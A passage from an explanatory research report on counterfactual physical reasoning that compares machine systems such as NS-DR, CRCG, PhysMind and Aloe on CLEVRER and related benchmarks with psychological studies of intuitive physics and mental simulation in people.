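| Frame | Collision in the video | Without blue |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Cyan and green | Unchanged, since blue hasn't touched anything yet |
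| 55 | Green and blue | Doesn't happen; green must be simulated from here |
| 100 | Purple and cyan | Unchanged, since no path leads from blue to either object |

Cyan touched green at frame 30, before green met blue. A collision can affect only what happens after it, so cyan and purple keep their observed paths and still collide at frame 100. Only green needs to be simulated, starting at frame 55. Because blue no longer deflects it, green goes on to hit orange at frame 90, a collision that isn't in the video. When Ishay and colleagues ran the simulator from the first frame instead, it missed both later collisions.

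The graph contains only collisions that actually happened, so it can't show in advance that green will hit orange. CRCG handles such new collisions during the simulation. At each frame it does the following:

1. Simulate every remaining object one frame ahead.
2. For each object still on its observed path, replace the simulated position with the observed one.
3. Stop doing this for an object once the graph marks it as affected, once it collides with an object that has already left its observed path, or once the video ends.

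In the example, orange leaves its observed path at frame 90, when green hits it.

This also makes better use of the observed video. NS-DR takes only the starting positions and motion from the video and simulates the rest. CRCG keeps every part of the observed paths that the removal doesn't change, so its answer reflects whatever shaped those paths, including effects the simulator models badly.

### What the video had already settled

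Ishay and colleagues use an approximate version of CRCG for simulators that give only a final yes or no, with no access to individual frames. If two objects collided in the video and neither was affected at that moment, the answer is yes. If either object is the removed one, or if the two never collided and neither was ever affected, the answer is no. Otherwise, the method keeps the simulator's answer.

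They applied this to NS-DR's answers on CLEVRER's validation set, which contains 33,051 counterfactual options:

| Options | Number | NS-DR | NS-DR with approximate CRCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined by the video | 20,558 | 75.3% | 95.1% |
| Not determined | 12,493 | 71.8% | 71.8% |

The first row shows how much simulation error contributed to NS-DR's mistakes. For the options in this row, a perfect simulator would have reproduced motion that was already in the video. NS-DR still got a quarter of them wrong, and those mistakes make up about 59% of all its wrong judgements. Reading the answers off the video, with no change to the simulator, removed nearly half of its errors.

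It also shows that many of the questions are easier than they sound. In about 47% of them, the object to be removed never hit anything, according to *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), the paper that introduced the Aloe network. A system must still recognise that removing such an object changes nothing, and here a hand-written rule does this.

The approximate version can fail even with perfect perception of the video. Suppose green hits blue, and later purple hits cyan. The graph has no path from blue to purple or cyan, so the rule predicts that purple and cyan would still collide without blue. But without blue in the way, green continues and hits cyan, which changes course and never meets purple. The full version detects this because it checks for new collisions at every frame. Such cases are rare in CLEVRER, as the 95.1% suggests.

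Ishay and colleagues also added two modules. One cleans up the objects' tracks by filling in missing frames and following the top of each object instead of its centre. When something partly hides an object, the centre of its visible part jumps, while the top usually stays in view. The other module is a very simple simulator that moves each object in a straight line, slows it at a constant rate, and reports a collision when two objects come close enough. The results on the validation set separate the contributions:

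| System | Options right | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | 74.0% | 41.6% |
| With cleaned tracks | 76.0% | 43.1% |
| With approximate CRCG | 86.2% | 64.6% |
| With approximate CRCG and cleaned tracks | 89.0% | 70.8% |
| With all three | 91.5% | 75.4% |

On the test set, the changes together raised NS-DR's accuracy from 42.2% to 78.3%. Most of the gain came from the causal graph. On the options that the video doesn't determine, the final version reached 82.8%, compared with 71.8% for plain NS-DR. So straight lines and cleaner tracks worked better than a trained neural network even on these harder cases.

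For VRDP, which fits a physics engine to each video, CRCG raised the test score from 84.3% to 87.8%, and the two modules brought it to 90.7%. The gain is smaller because VRDP's simulator is better. It was already right on 94.1% of the options that the video doesn't determine.

The cleaned tracks helped most on explanatory questions, which ask about causes, raising NS-DR's accuracy from 79.3% to 99.7% on the validation set. Errors in tracking objects had caused it to get about a fifth of these questions wrong, while its reasoning was almost perfect.

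In a related experiment, Ishay and colleagues used language models in place of a simulator. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of videos from CRAFT, a benchmark in which objects fall and slide among ramps and baskets. In one example, a cyan circle hits a yellow circle and a purple triangle enters the basket. Asked whether the triangle would end up in the basket without the cyan circle, the model answered no, although the cyan circle never touched the triangle. On questions from the easier test set whose answers could be determined from the description, GPT-3.5 was right 57.6% of the time. When Ishay and colleagues asked instead whether the event had happened, its accuracy rose to 91.6%. GPT-3.5 could find the relevant fact but often failed to infer that the imagined change wouldn't affect it. GPT-4 scored 92.6% on the original questions and 93.0% on the reworded ones.

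### Building a simulator for each video

NS-DR learns one simulator from thousands of videos. PhysMind, the 2026 system that reconstructs a scene and fits its physics, builds a separate simulator for each video without training on CLEVRER. Yang and colleagues designed it to avoid dividing time into steps, which is one source of accumulated error.

The length of a simulator's time steps can change its prediction for the ball in the tabletop scene. The ball starts at 40 cm per second and slows by 10 cm per second every second, so without the cylinder it stops after 80 cm, short of the red cube at 95 cm. A crude simulator that updates the speed once a second moves the ball 40, 30, 20 and 10 cm, a total of 100 cm, and wrongly predicts that it hits the cube. With half-second steps, the total is 90 cm. PhysMind instead uses the exact formulas for sliding and falling objects to calculate when the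 next two objects will touch, works out their new velocities, and continues.

When Yang and colleagues replaced these formulas with fixed-step calculation, accuracy over all question types fell from 73.1% to 30.8% on 100 CLEVRER videos. Calculating in steps doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called ATW, in which a VLM chooses how to model a scene, checks the simulated motion against the video, and decides which experiments to run. Its general-purpose simulator did better than PhysMind's formulas when both used the same method to fit the physical quantities. The fitting method mattered far more than the choice between simulator and formulas. With the same number of simulations, the simulator led to 43.5% correct answers when the quantities were guessed at random, and 82.8% when a search repeatedly sampled near the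 best guesses so far.

Both groups also tested whether a VLM needs the simulator once it has an accurate description of the motion. PhysMind's score on counterfactual questions fell from 71.9% with the simulator to 16.2% when the VLM received only the observed trajectories, while its score on predictive questions rose slightly, from 60.0% to 61.4%. A VLM can often extend a visible path by a short distance, but the observed trajectories don't show the path an object would have taken without a collision. In the corresponding test of ATW, the VLM received tracks, outlines and geometry and answered 9.7% of the counterfactual questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Building and running the scene once raised this to 70.8%.

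Errors still accumulate as the simulation runs, but they are no longer the main cause of mistakes. Yang and colleagues traced 117 of PhysMind's mistakes to their earliest visible cause. In 37 cases the system had located or tracked an object wrongly, and in 33 it had misjudged the observed motion, such as the timing of a collision. In another 23, small deviations in the path grew until the simulation got a contact wrong. Objects barely in view accounted for 15 of the rest.

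Running a simulation also does not always beat asking a VLM directly. On ContPhy, a benchmark with cloth, ropes, soft balls and liquids, ATW answered 63.0% of the counterfactual questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 69.5% correctly without a simulator. These materials are harder to reconstruct from a video than sliding cubes, and a badly reconstructed scene gives wrong answers even when the system simulates it accurately.

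Tests on real footage have a further problem, because nobody can film what would have happened. Zeng and colleagues recorded 20 billiards scenes from several angles and asked what would change without a certain ball. They kept only questions that human observers could answer with high confidence. ATW answered 17 correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 7. The exact scores mean little with so few questions, and the selection favours cases with an obvious outcome.

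### Scores on the counterfactual questions

The table below compares these systems with four others. The first two are Aloe and its extension, ODDN-Aloe. The third, DCL, resembles NS-DR but learns about objects and events from questions and answers instead of detailed labels. The fourth, a network described in *SRNN* (2025), turns a video into a written description, which a language model uses to answer the questions.

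| System | Options right | Questions right | Questions from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.1% | 10.3% | Test set |
| MAC (V+) | 63.5% | 25.1% | Test set |
| NS-DR | 74.1% | 42.2% | Test set |
| DCL | 80.4% | 46.5% | Test set |
| SRNN | 84.7% | 58.0% | Validation set |
| Aloe | 91.4% | 75.6% | Test set |
| NS-DR with CRCG and both modules | 90.7% | 78.3% | Test set |
| ODDN-Aloe | 93.0% | 80.1% | Test set |
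| VRDP | 94.8% | 84.3% | Test set |
| VRDP with CRCG | 96.1% | 87.8% | Test set |
| VRDP with CRCG and both modules | 96.6% | 90.7% | Test set |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.5% | 25.4% | 1,000 validation videos |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 1,000 validation videos |
| PhysMind | 88.1% | 70.6% | 1,000 validation videos |
| ATW | 90.3% | 75.2% | 1,000 validation videos |

It matters little that some scores come from validation questions and others from test questions. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) reports validation scores because the server that marks the test answers was unavailable, and notes that the test results it did have followed the same trends. For NS-DR and VRDP, validation and test scores are within one point of each other. Some papers pool all question types, which is a bigger obstacle to comparison. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) gives per-option accuracies of 85 to 91% for small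 VLMs trained on CLEVRER, but these include descriptive and explanatory questions, so they don't belong in this table.

Training makes a larger difference. The last four systems had no training on CLEVRER, and GPT-5.5 saw only eight frames of each video. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which received the video itself, scored almost exactly the same as MAC (V+) did in 2019 after training on the benchmark.

Aloe and ODDN-Aloe beat plain NS-DR by more than 30 points, although neither runs an explicit simulation. This may be partly because they were trained on correct answers about altered scenes, while NS-DR's simulator was not. Even so, a system that simulates everything from the first frame with an inaccurate simulator can do worse than one that doesn't explicitly simulate.

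## Whether people answer such questions by running a mental simulation

NS-DR, VRDP and PhysMind all infer the state of a scene, alter it and run it forward. The design follows a theory of human thought. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain builds models of the world and runs them, much as an engineer tests a bridge design before building it. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, lists nearly the same ingredients for people: a mental model of the world and the ability to intervene on it and simulate what follows. If people succeed this way, that is some reason to build machines that do the same. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports no strong consensus among psychologists about how much people simulate.

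### A physics engine in the head

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, turned Craik's idea into a model that quantitatively predicts people's answers. Their proposed mechanism, the *intuitive physics engine*, simulates how objects move in small time steps using approximate rules, like the software in a video game. It runs several times from slightly different starting points because someone who glances at a tower of blocks can't be sure exactly where each block is.

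To predict how people answer "Will this tower fall?", the model does the following:

1. Shift each block at random, typically by about 20% of the length of its shorter side.
2. Add a small random force, about as strong as a light tap.
3. Run the physics and record f, the share of blocks that fall.
4. Repeat, and average over the N runs:

$$\text{judgement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

Suppose the model runs five simulations of a ten-block tower. All the blocks fall in two runs, four blocks fall in one, and none fall in the other two. The judgement is the average fraction of blocks that fall, (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.48, so the model predicts an answer near the middle of the scale.

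Thirteen people rated 60 such towers, six times each. Their average ratings correlated 0.92 with the model's and only 0.64 with those from a single exact simulation. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but both people and the model rated it among the most unstable because almost any small shift brings it down.

Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise to fit these ratings, so some of the agreement is built in. Better evidence comes from their other experiments, where they kept the same uncertainty about positions and changed only what the new task required, such as the strength of a bump. Each time they compared the full model with a version that ignored something relevant:

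| Question | Full model | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Which way will the tower fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no uncertainty) |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are ten times as heavy? | 0.80 | 0.63 (equal masses) |
| Which way will it fall, with the same mix of blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (equal masses) |
| If someone bumps the table, will more red or yellow blocks fall off? | 0.89 | 0.68 (obstacles on the table ignored) |
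| The same, with the direction of the bump marked | 0.86 | 0.64 (obstacles ignored) |

The bump questions are the most similar to the what-if questions in this report because they ask about an imagined intervention. Only ten people answered them, but each judged many scenes.

When people saw the same tower more than once, their answers varied about as much as if each answer were based on only three to seven simulation runs. For an event with probability one half, an estimate from five runs is typically off by 22 percentage points.

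### Judging a cause by imagining it away

Predicting a fall requires no counterfactual. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, studied a judgement that may require one. In their video clips, billiard ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. Did A cause B to go through? According to their *counterfactual simulation model*, the answer depends on how likely it is that the outcome would have been different without A:

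$$P(C\to e)=P(e'\neq e\mid S,\ \text{remove}(C))$$

C is the possible cause, e is what happened to B, S is everything that happened in the clip, and e′ is the outcome with C removed. Like CRCG, the model keeps B on its observed path until the removal makes a difference, here at the collision. From then on, it changes B's direction slightly and at random at every step. If B goes through the gate in the clip but misses it in 800 of 1,000 runs without A, A's score is 0.8.

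In a first study, 41 people judged what would have happened without A in 18 clips, and another 41 judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome. The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.96. However, the clips also differed in what actually happened, so people might have been responding to the collisions themselves.

The next experiment, with 82 people, ruled out this explanation by using pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In one clip, a brick would have stopped B if A hadn't knocked B onto another path. In the other, the brick was out of the way, and B would have reached the gate even without the collision. People said that A caused B to go through in the first clip and gave much lower ratings in the second. If they had considered only the actual motion, they would have given the same answer for both. Other pairs differed only in whether a teleport was switched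 on, and people took this into account too, despite having little experience with teleports.

Causal and counterfactual ratings correlated somewhat more strongly among people who answered the counterfactual questions first (0.99) than among those who judged causes before counterfactuals were mentioned (0.92).

The model predicts people's ratings less well when a clip has two possible causes. Suppose B hits A, A hits a third ball, E, and E goes through the gate. Without A, B would have knocked E in anyway, yet people still give A some of the credit. Across 32 such clips, the formula above correlated only 0.61 with the ratings of 41 people. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore added two more counterfactual tests. The first is whether moving the ball being judged slightly would change exactly when and where E goes in. The second is whether that ball would have made the difference if the other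 possible cause had been absent. With these tests, the correlation rose to 0.87.

A rival model that used ten visible cues, such as contact and speed, and no simulation reached 0.77. Its most useful cue, whether the ball passed force on to E, gives the same result in these clips as the test of moving the ball slightly, so the two accounts overlap more than their descriptions suggest. The counterfactual model also does poorly when one ball knocks E in just before another would have. Almost everyone gave the first ball full credit, but the model assigned it less.

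### Where people look

In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues looked for signs of simulation in the eye movements of 30 people watching 18 billiard clips. Ten people judged what would have happened without ball A, ten judged whether A caused or prevented the outcome, and ten judged only how ball B's path ended. Before the collision, 22% of the rapid eye movements in the first group and 23% in the second landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 6% in the third. The people judging causes looked at this path even though their instructions never mentioned counterfactuals. Those who looked at it more gave ratings closer to the model's predictions (a correlation of 0.79, but across only ten people).

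These looks came before the collision, so they concern what would happen without A, not what would have happened. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that it makes sense for people who know the question is coming to work out the answer while they watch. *What would have happened?* separates the two kinds of judgement by adding a block that sits in front of the gate and sometimes moves during the clip. Only someone who answers afterwards can take into account whether the block moved. People's causal judgements required working out what would have happened, which includes the step that Pearl calls abduction.

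The eye movements do not settle whether people compute the ball's position moment by moment. Without A, the ball would often have rolled in a straight line, which people could extend without such a computation. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes the debate as centring on whether the brain repeatedly updates the state of the objects over short intervals, as a physics engine does, or gets to the answer more directly.

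### Errors that a simulation should not make

Many people wrongly believe that an object dropped from an aeroplane falls straight down, when it actually keeps the plane's forward speed. Defenders of the simulation account reply that such mistakes tend to appear when people reason from still diagrams or verbal descriptions. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* contrasts people's everyday skill at stacking dishes in elaborate arrangements with their trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations.

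*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) reports an error with moving scenes that this reply doesn't cover. Sixty people watched clips, each about 0.7 seconds long, of a pink sphere falling toward a hole in the grass while a cannonball flew toward the sphere. They then estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. At another point they saw the same scene and estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The average estimate was 37.4% for the first question and 44.7% for the second, although the second outcome can't be more likely than the first.

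That is logically impossible, because every case in which both things happen is also a case in which the sphere lands on the grass. It is also a problem for the intuitive physics engine. If people run a set of simulations and count, the runs with a hit and a landing on the grass can't outnumber all the runs with a landing on the grass. Using different runs for the two questions could occasionally reverse the order, but not consistently, and 72% of people made the error on average across the scenes. Larger experiments ruled out several misreadings of the question. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some physical set-ups and not in others.

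Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accept the finding but argue that it counts only against complete simulation. The first question doesn't mention the cannonball, so people may sometimes leave it out. Let H be a hit, G a landing on the grass, and s the probability that people simulate the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. Then the estimate for the grass is

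$$p(G)=s\,\big[p(H)\,p(G\mid H)+(1-p(H))\,p(G\mid \text{no }H)\big]+(1-s)\,p(G\mid \text{no }H)$$

The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so its estimate is p(H) p(G | H). Suppose the sphere is right above the hole, the chance of a hit is 80%, and the sphere lands on the grass 90% of the time after a hit and 5% of the time when there is no hit. The chance of both events is then 72%, and the true chance of landing on the grass is 73%. With s = 0.87, the estimate for the grass drops to 64%, which produces the error because it is below the 72% for both events.

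Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 new participants and 15 scenes. The model predicts that the error depends on where the sphere starts and how directly the cannonball is aimed, and the results mostly matched this prediction. The best value of s was 0.87, and the predicted size of the error correlated 0.91 with the observed size across scenes. In scenes like the original ones, people rated both events 9 points more likely than the grass alone. Over all 15 scenes, they rated both events 6 points less likely than the grass alone, as logic requires. People also made the error from two starting positions where the model predicted almost no error.

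The fit supports the idea that people leave the cannonball out, but it is weaker evidence for simulation than the name suggests. Bass and colleagues took p(H), p(G | H) and p(G | no H) from the participants' own ratings. The formula describes how people combine these estimates, and it would work equally well if the estimates came from memory or a rule of thumb.

*Limits on the use of simulation in physical reasoning* (2019) reports that people routinely lose track of which object is which, and often put important events in the wrong order when predicting what will happen. The formula for the cannonball doesn't address either mistake.

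### Rules of thumb and learned patterns

People might judge towers without simulating anything, by recognising that tall, lopsided ones tend to fall. Battaglia and colleagues tested this by predicting the ratings from features such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These predictions were consistently worse than the engine's, and the features had to be adapted to each experiment. This is good evidence that people don't rely on a short list of obvious features, but it doesn't rule out that they use richer patterns of the kind a large neural network can learn from experience.

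*Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) criticises the idea that people mostly compute exact trajectories from accurate science. Battaglia and colleagues claim less than that, since their engine is approximate and, by their own analysis, people may switch to rules of thumb when a simulation would take too much time and precision. But each concession makes the theory harder to test, because almost any pattern of answers fits if people may leave out any object or stop simulating whenever it gets difficult. *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets out three commitments that a simulation theory can't give up, and argues that these commitments make the theory less plausible.

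Recent work tends to combine the two views. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) proposes that people both simulate and use shortcuts, because simulation alone doesn't fully explain their answers in demanding or unfamiliar situations. Such a model has to predict when people will switch between the two.

Other studies look at the mental processes that a simulation would need. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* reports that people's short-term memory of towers is biased toward physical stability. The random shifts in Battaglia and colleagues' model have no such bias, so the model may misrepresent what people remember. Brain imaging hasn't isolated a physics engine. *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* found that brain areas that respond when people follow moving objects also respond more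 when people have to remember many locations in a grid. Activity there could reflect a simulation or just the effort of keeping track of where things are.

### What this implies for machines

A machine can give human-like answers without working the way people do. Predictions based on the ten visible cues came fairly close to people's ratings of the billiard clips without any simulation, and a network could learn many more such cues. High accuracy is even weaker evidence of a human-like process, since an exact simulator would predict that the delicately balanced tower stands, while people expect it to fall. Shared mistakes are more informative, but a network trained on human answers could learn those too.

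The clips with the brick would make a better test for machines than another set of unrelated questions. A system that uses only the motion of the balls must give the same answer for both clips in a pair, so one that gives different answers must have used the brick. It may still have learned only that bricks in certain places go with certain answers. Adding something the system never saw in training, just as the teleport was new to people, would make that shortcut less likely to work.

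People's success doesn't show that a machine needs explicit code, either. Researchers wrote the intuitive physics engine as a program to predict people's judgements, and accurate predictions don't mean that the brain contains such a program. If people do simulate, they do it with a network of neurons in which nobody can look up or edit the mass of a ball, which fits the weak reading of what a causal model has to be. If they rely mostly on learned patterns, they answer many of these questions using something even less like a scene program.

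## Networks that answer without an explicit program

If people answer some what-if questions from learned patterns, machines might too. Aloe, a DeepMind network with no question program and no simulator, scored 75.6% on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, compared with 46.5% for DCL, then the best system that ran explicit question programs.

This is the main evidence against the claim that such questions require an explicit program. The strength of this evidence depends on whether Aloe learned how objects would move in an altered scene or only patterns that tend to give the right answer on CLEVRER.

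### How Aloe works

Few parts of the design, which *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* describes, are specific to CLEVRER:

1. Take 25 frames of the video at a low resolution.
2. Split each frame into eight regions, ideally with one object in each, and describe each region by a list of 16 numbers. A network called MONet does this. It learns from the frames alone, without labels that mark the objects.
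3. Line up the resulting 200 lists with similar lists for the words of the question, plus one extra list for the answer.
4. Pass everything through a *transformer*, the type of network that language models use. In each of its 28 layers, every list takes in information from all the others and gives more weight to the ones that seem relevant. This operation is called self-attention.
5. Convert the answer list into a word or, for multiple choice, into the probability that an option is true.

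The transformer can therefore relate a cube in the third frame directly to a sphere in the twentieth, or to the word "sphere" in the question. It also has to identify which lists describe the same object, because MONet often changes their order between frames.

Aloe trains on correct answers and, at the same time, on a second task that needs no labels. The system hides one object in each frame, and the transformer has to predict its list of numbers from everything else. If μ<sub>ti</sub> is the list for region i of frame t, and the hat marks a prediction, training minimises

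$$\text{answer error}+0.01\sum_{\text{hidden }(t,i)}\lVert\hat\mu_{ti}-\mu_{ti}\rVert^2$$

To find out which parts mattered, the DeepMind team removed or replaced them one at a time. The scores are for whole questions:

| Version | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Aloe | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| No hidden-object task | 91.0% | 92.8% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
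| Attention within each frame, then between whole frames | 80.6% | 87.4% | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Image patches instead of objects | 74.9% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| No self-attention | 45.4% | 16.0% | 27.7% | 9.9% |

Without self-attention, Aloe's counterfactual score was no better than random guessing, even though that version had more weights than the full model. Using image patches instead of objects lowered the score by more than 40 points. So Aloe has no explicit program, but it depends on dividing the scene into objects, which is also NS-DR's first step.

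The hidden-object task made a bigger difference when labels were scarce. Trained on half of the labelled questions, Aloe answered 37% of the counterfactual ones correctly with the task and 13% without it. Even with the task, Aloe needs many correct answers about altered scenes as training data, which a system with an accurate simulator doesn't need.

Later researchers kept Aloe's question-answering part and improved its inputs. *SlotFormer* (2022) matched the original results with 12 layers instead of 28, because its object finder tracks each object more consistently. *Causal-JEPA* changed the hidden-object task. An object hidden in one frame is usually visible in the frames around it, so a network can fill the gap by interpolating. *Causal-JEPA* hides an object in every observed frame except the first, so the network has to infer the object's path from its effects on other objects. Hiding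 four of the seven object slots this way raised accuracy on counterfactual questions to 68.8%, from 47.7% when nothing was hidden in the observed frames. Despite its name, *Causal-JEPA* claims only that the network learns which objects help to predict which others, not that it identifies true causes.

### Blickets

Aloe also did well on tests of other kinds of unobserved state. In CATER, an object can end up under a cone that then moves, and the system has to pick the object's final position from 36 squares. With a fixed camera, Aloe was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a network designed for tracking and trained on the true positions of hidden objects.

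The other test, *ACRE*, is closer to a what-if question. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) based it on experiments with young children, in which a machine lights up when someone puts a "Blicket" on it. Blickets look like any other object, so the children have to work out which objects are Blickets from a few trials. Each *ACRE* problem shows six trials with CLEVR-style objects and then asks what the machine would do with another selection. The possible answers are on, off and undetermined. Here is an example with five objects:

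| Trial | On the machine | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | On |
| 2 | B | Off |
| 3 | A and B | On |
| 4 | C | Off |
| 5 | C and D | On |
| 6 | D and E | On |

Trial 1 is direct evidence that A is a Blicket. The evidence for D is indirect, because the machine lit up with C and D on it, and C does nothing by itself. B was on the machine when it lit up in trial 3, but A accounts for that, and B alone had no effect. Recognising that B is not a Blicket is called *screening-off*.

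E is the difficult case because it has been on the machine only with D, which would have turned on the light anyway. E may or may not be a Blicket, so the correct answer for E alone is "undetermined". This is called *backward blocking*. Counting how often the light was on can't lead to this answer, since the light was on every time E was on the machine, as it was for A.

There are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways to label the five objects as Blickets or non-Blickets, and only two fit all six trials. These two are the same for A, B, C and D but differ for E. As with the two models of the ball and the block, the data don't determine which is correct, but here a system gets credit for recognising this.

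The following results come from a version in which the machine lights up in three of the six trials during training and in four during testing:

| System | Direct | Indirect | Screening-off | Backward blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-RW, which counts co-occurrences | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| CNN-BERT, a transformer on whole images | 56.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| MXGNet, a network for visual puzzles | 15.2% | 5.4% | 42.6% | 56.4% |
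| NS-Opt, which fits a causal model | 94.7% | 88.4% | 82.8% | 16.1% |
| Aloe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 99.0% | 94.5% |

The DeepMind team emphasise the contrast between 94.5% and 16.1% on backward blocking. This contrast means little on its own, because the right answer to a backward-blocking question is always "undetermined", so a system that gave no other answer would score 100%. MXGNet has the second-best score on these questions and fails nearly everything else. Aloe's result is impressive because it also gets almost all the direct and screening-off questions right, so it must be distinguishing between the cases. Aloe does worse than NS-Opt on indirect evidence.

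NS-Opt fits one set of equations to the six trials in each problem, but recognising an undetermined case requires comparing all the explanations that fit. If the objects are correctly recognised, a few lines of code that check all 32 possibilities would answer every question about the example, so NS-Opt's failure isn't evidence against programs in general. The result does show that an explicit causal model isn't enough, and that a network can learn from examples when to withhold an answer.

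### An audit of the counterfactual questions

The DeepMind team noticed, while analysing Aloe's answers on CLEVRER, that many counterfactual questions don't require imagining anything. In 47% of them, as mentioned earlier, the removed object never hits anything. About 45% of the rest have the same answer as the corresponding question about the actual video. For example, the removed sphere may have hit a cube, but all the answer options concern collisions elsewhere on the table.

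Together these make up about 71% of the questions (0.47 + 0.45 × 0.53). A system that described the video perfectly but ignored the words "if the sphere is removed" would therefore score around 71%, far above NS-DR and DCL and not much below Aloe. So Aloe's lead over DCL could in principle come entirely from better perception.

The team therefore tested Aloe on the remaining 29% alone, and it got 59.8% of them right. Ignoring the removal would score zero on these questions, because it gets at least one option wrong in each. Random guessing gets about 10% of all counterfactual questions right. The team conclude that Aloe can do "some amount of true counterfactual reasoning".

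That seems fair, but the audit rules out only one shortcut. A network could also learn that removing an object prevents every later collision in a chain that object started. This rule takes the removal into account and would often be right, but it doesn't require working out where the remaining objects would have gone instead. Ishay and colleagues' causal graph shows how much a similar rule can settle. Ruling out this shortcut would require scoring Aloe separately on collisions that occur only in the altered scene.

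Aloe's attention weights hint at how it reaches its answers. In one example, the question was which collisions would not happen without a cyan cylinder, and the first option named a brown and a green object. One part of the last layer gave most weight to those two objects, but shifted to the cylinder when the cylinder seemed about to hit the cubes. A network that tracks the cylinder's influence would be expected to do this. But the evidence comes from one part of the network and one video, and the team acknowledges that attention weights are harder to interpret than a program's steps.

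### Mechanism or regularity

The ball on the tabletop slows by 10 cm per second every second. A network that has seen thousands of such tables could learn that a ball starting at 40 cm per second stops after 80 cm. It could instead learn the rule for stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is the starting speed and a is the deceleration. Both give the same answer on tables like these. On a rougher table, where the ball slows by 20 cm per second every second, the rule gives 40 cm, but a network that had memorised the distance would still predict 80 cm.

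CLEVRER can't distinguish these possibilities, because the same software with the same physics produced its training and test videos. Two results described earlier suggest that Aloe learned regularities more than rules. A modified Aloe fell to near chance on CRIPP-VQA when friction or masses were unfamiliar, and Aloe scored low on the questions about objects that become much heavier. The second result is weaker evidence, because Aloe had only 25 training videos there and normally trains on thousands.

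Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested the same distinction in networks that generate video. They simulated simple 2D scenes, such as a ball moving at constant speed, and trained networks to continue a video from its first three frames. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest network they tried on all the scenes had an average velocity error of 0.012, which is nearly perfect because the measuring method alone produces an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither a hundred times more training videos nor a larger network reliably reduced it.

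A network trained on fast balls moving left and right sometimes made a slow ball turn around, though nothing had touched it. Another, trained on red balls and blue squares, could turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues conclude from such mistakes that the networks imitate the most similar training video, and that similarity depends most on colour, followed by size, velocity and shape.

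New combinations of familiar objects were much less of a problem. In this test, each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding. The networks trained on 60 of the 70 possible combinations and were tested on the other ten. With more training data, the share of physically implausible videos dropped from 67% to 10%. A benchmark with new combinations of familiar objects can therefore make a network look as if it has learned a law when it hasn't.

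These networks were small and learned only from the simulated scenes. *Apple-π* (2026) tests current video models and finds that they do better when a case involves one physical law than when it involves several in sequence, each starting from the result of the one before. The models also do worse on real footage than on simulated footage governed by the same laws.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravitation

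A more direct test of what a network has learned is to give it a new task that depends on the same mechanism. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried this with a transformer trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

According to Newton, the sun's mass and the planet's position and velocity determine where the planet goes next. The force on the planet also depends on the planet's own mass:

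$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

If the network predicts orbits by working out these quantities, it should learn to predict the force from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on correct forces and then used software to find a formula that matched its predictions. An orbit doesn't reveal the planet's own mass, so they supplied two correct forces for each test system, after which only the distance r varied. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't involve distance. The software found Newton's formula all five times from the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

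The general version of this test is the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow several. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose the state that the network should have learned, such as the board in a board game.
2. Make up many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. For example, label each board 0 or 1 at random.
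3. Train a separate copy of the network on a few examples of each task.
4. Check whether the copies treat two inputs alike when they have the same state, and differently when they don't.

If m<sub>D</sub>(x) is the answer that a copy trained on task D gives for input x, and φ(x) is the state, the two scores are

$$P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(m_D(x)\ne m_D(x')\mid\varphi(x)\ne\varphi(x')\big)$$

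They then rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

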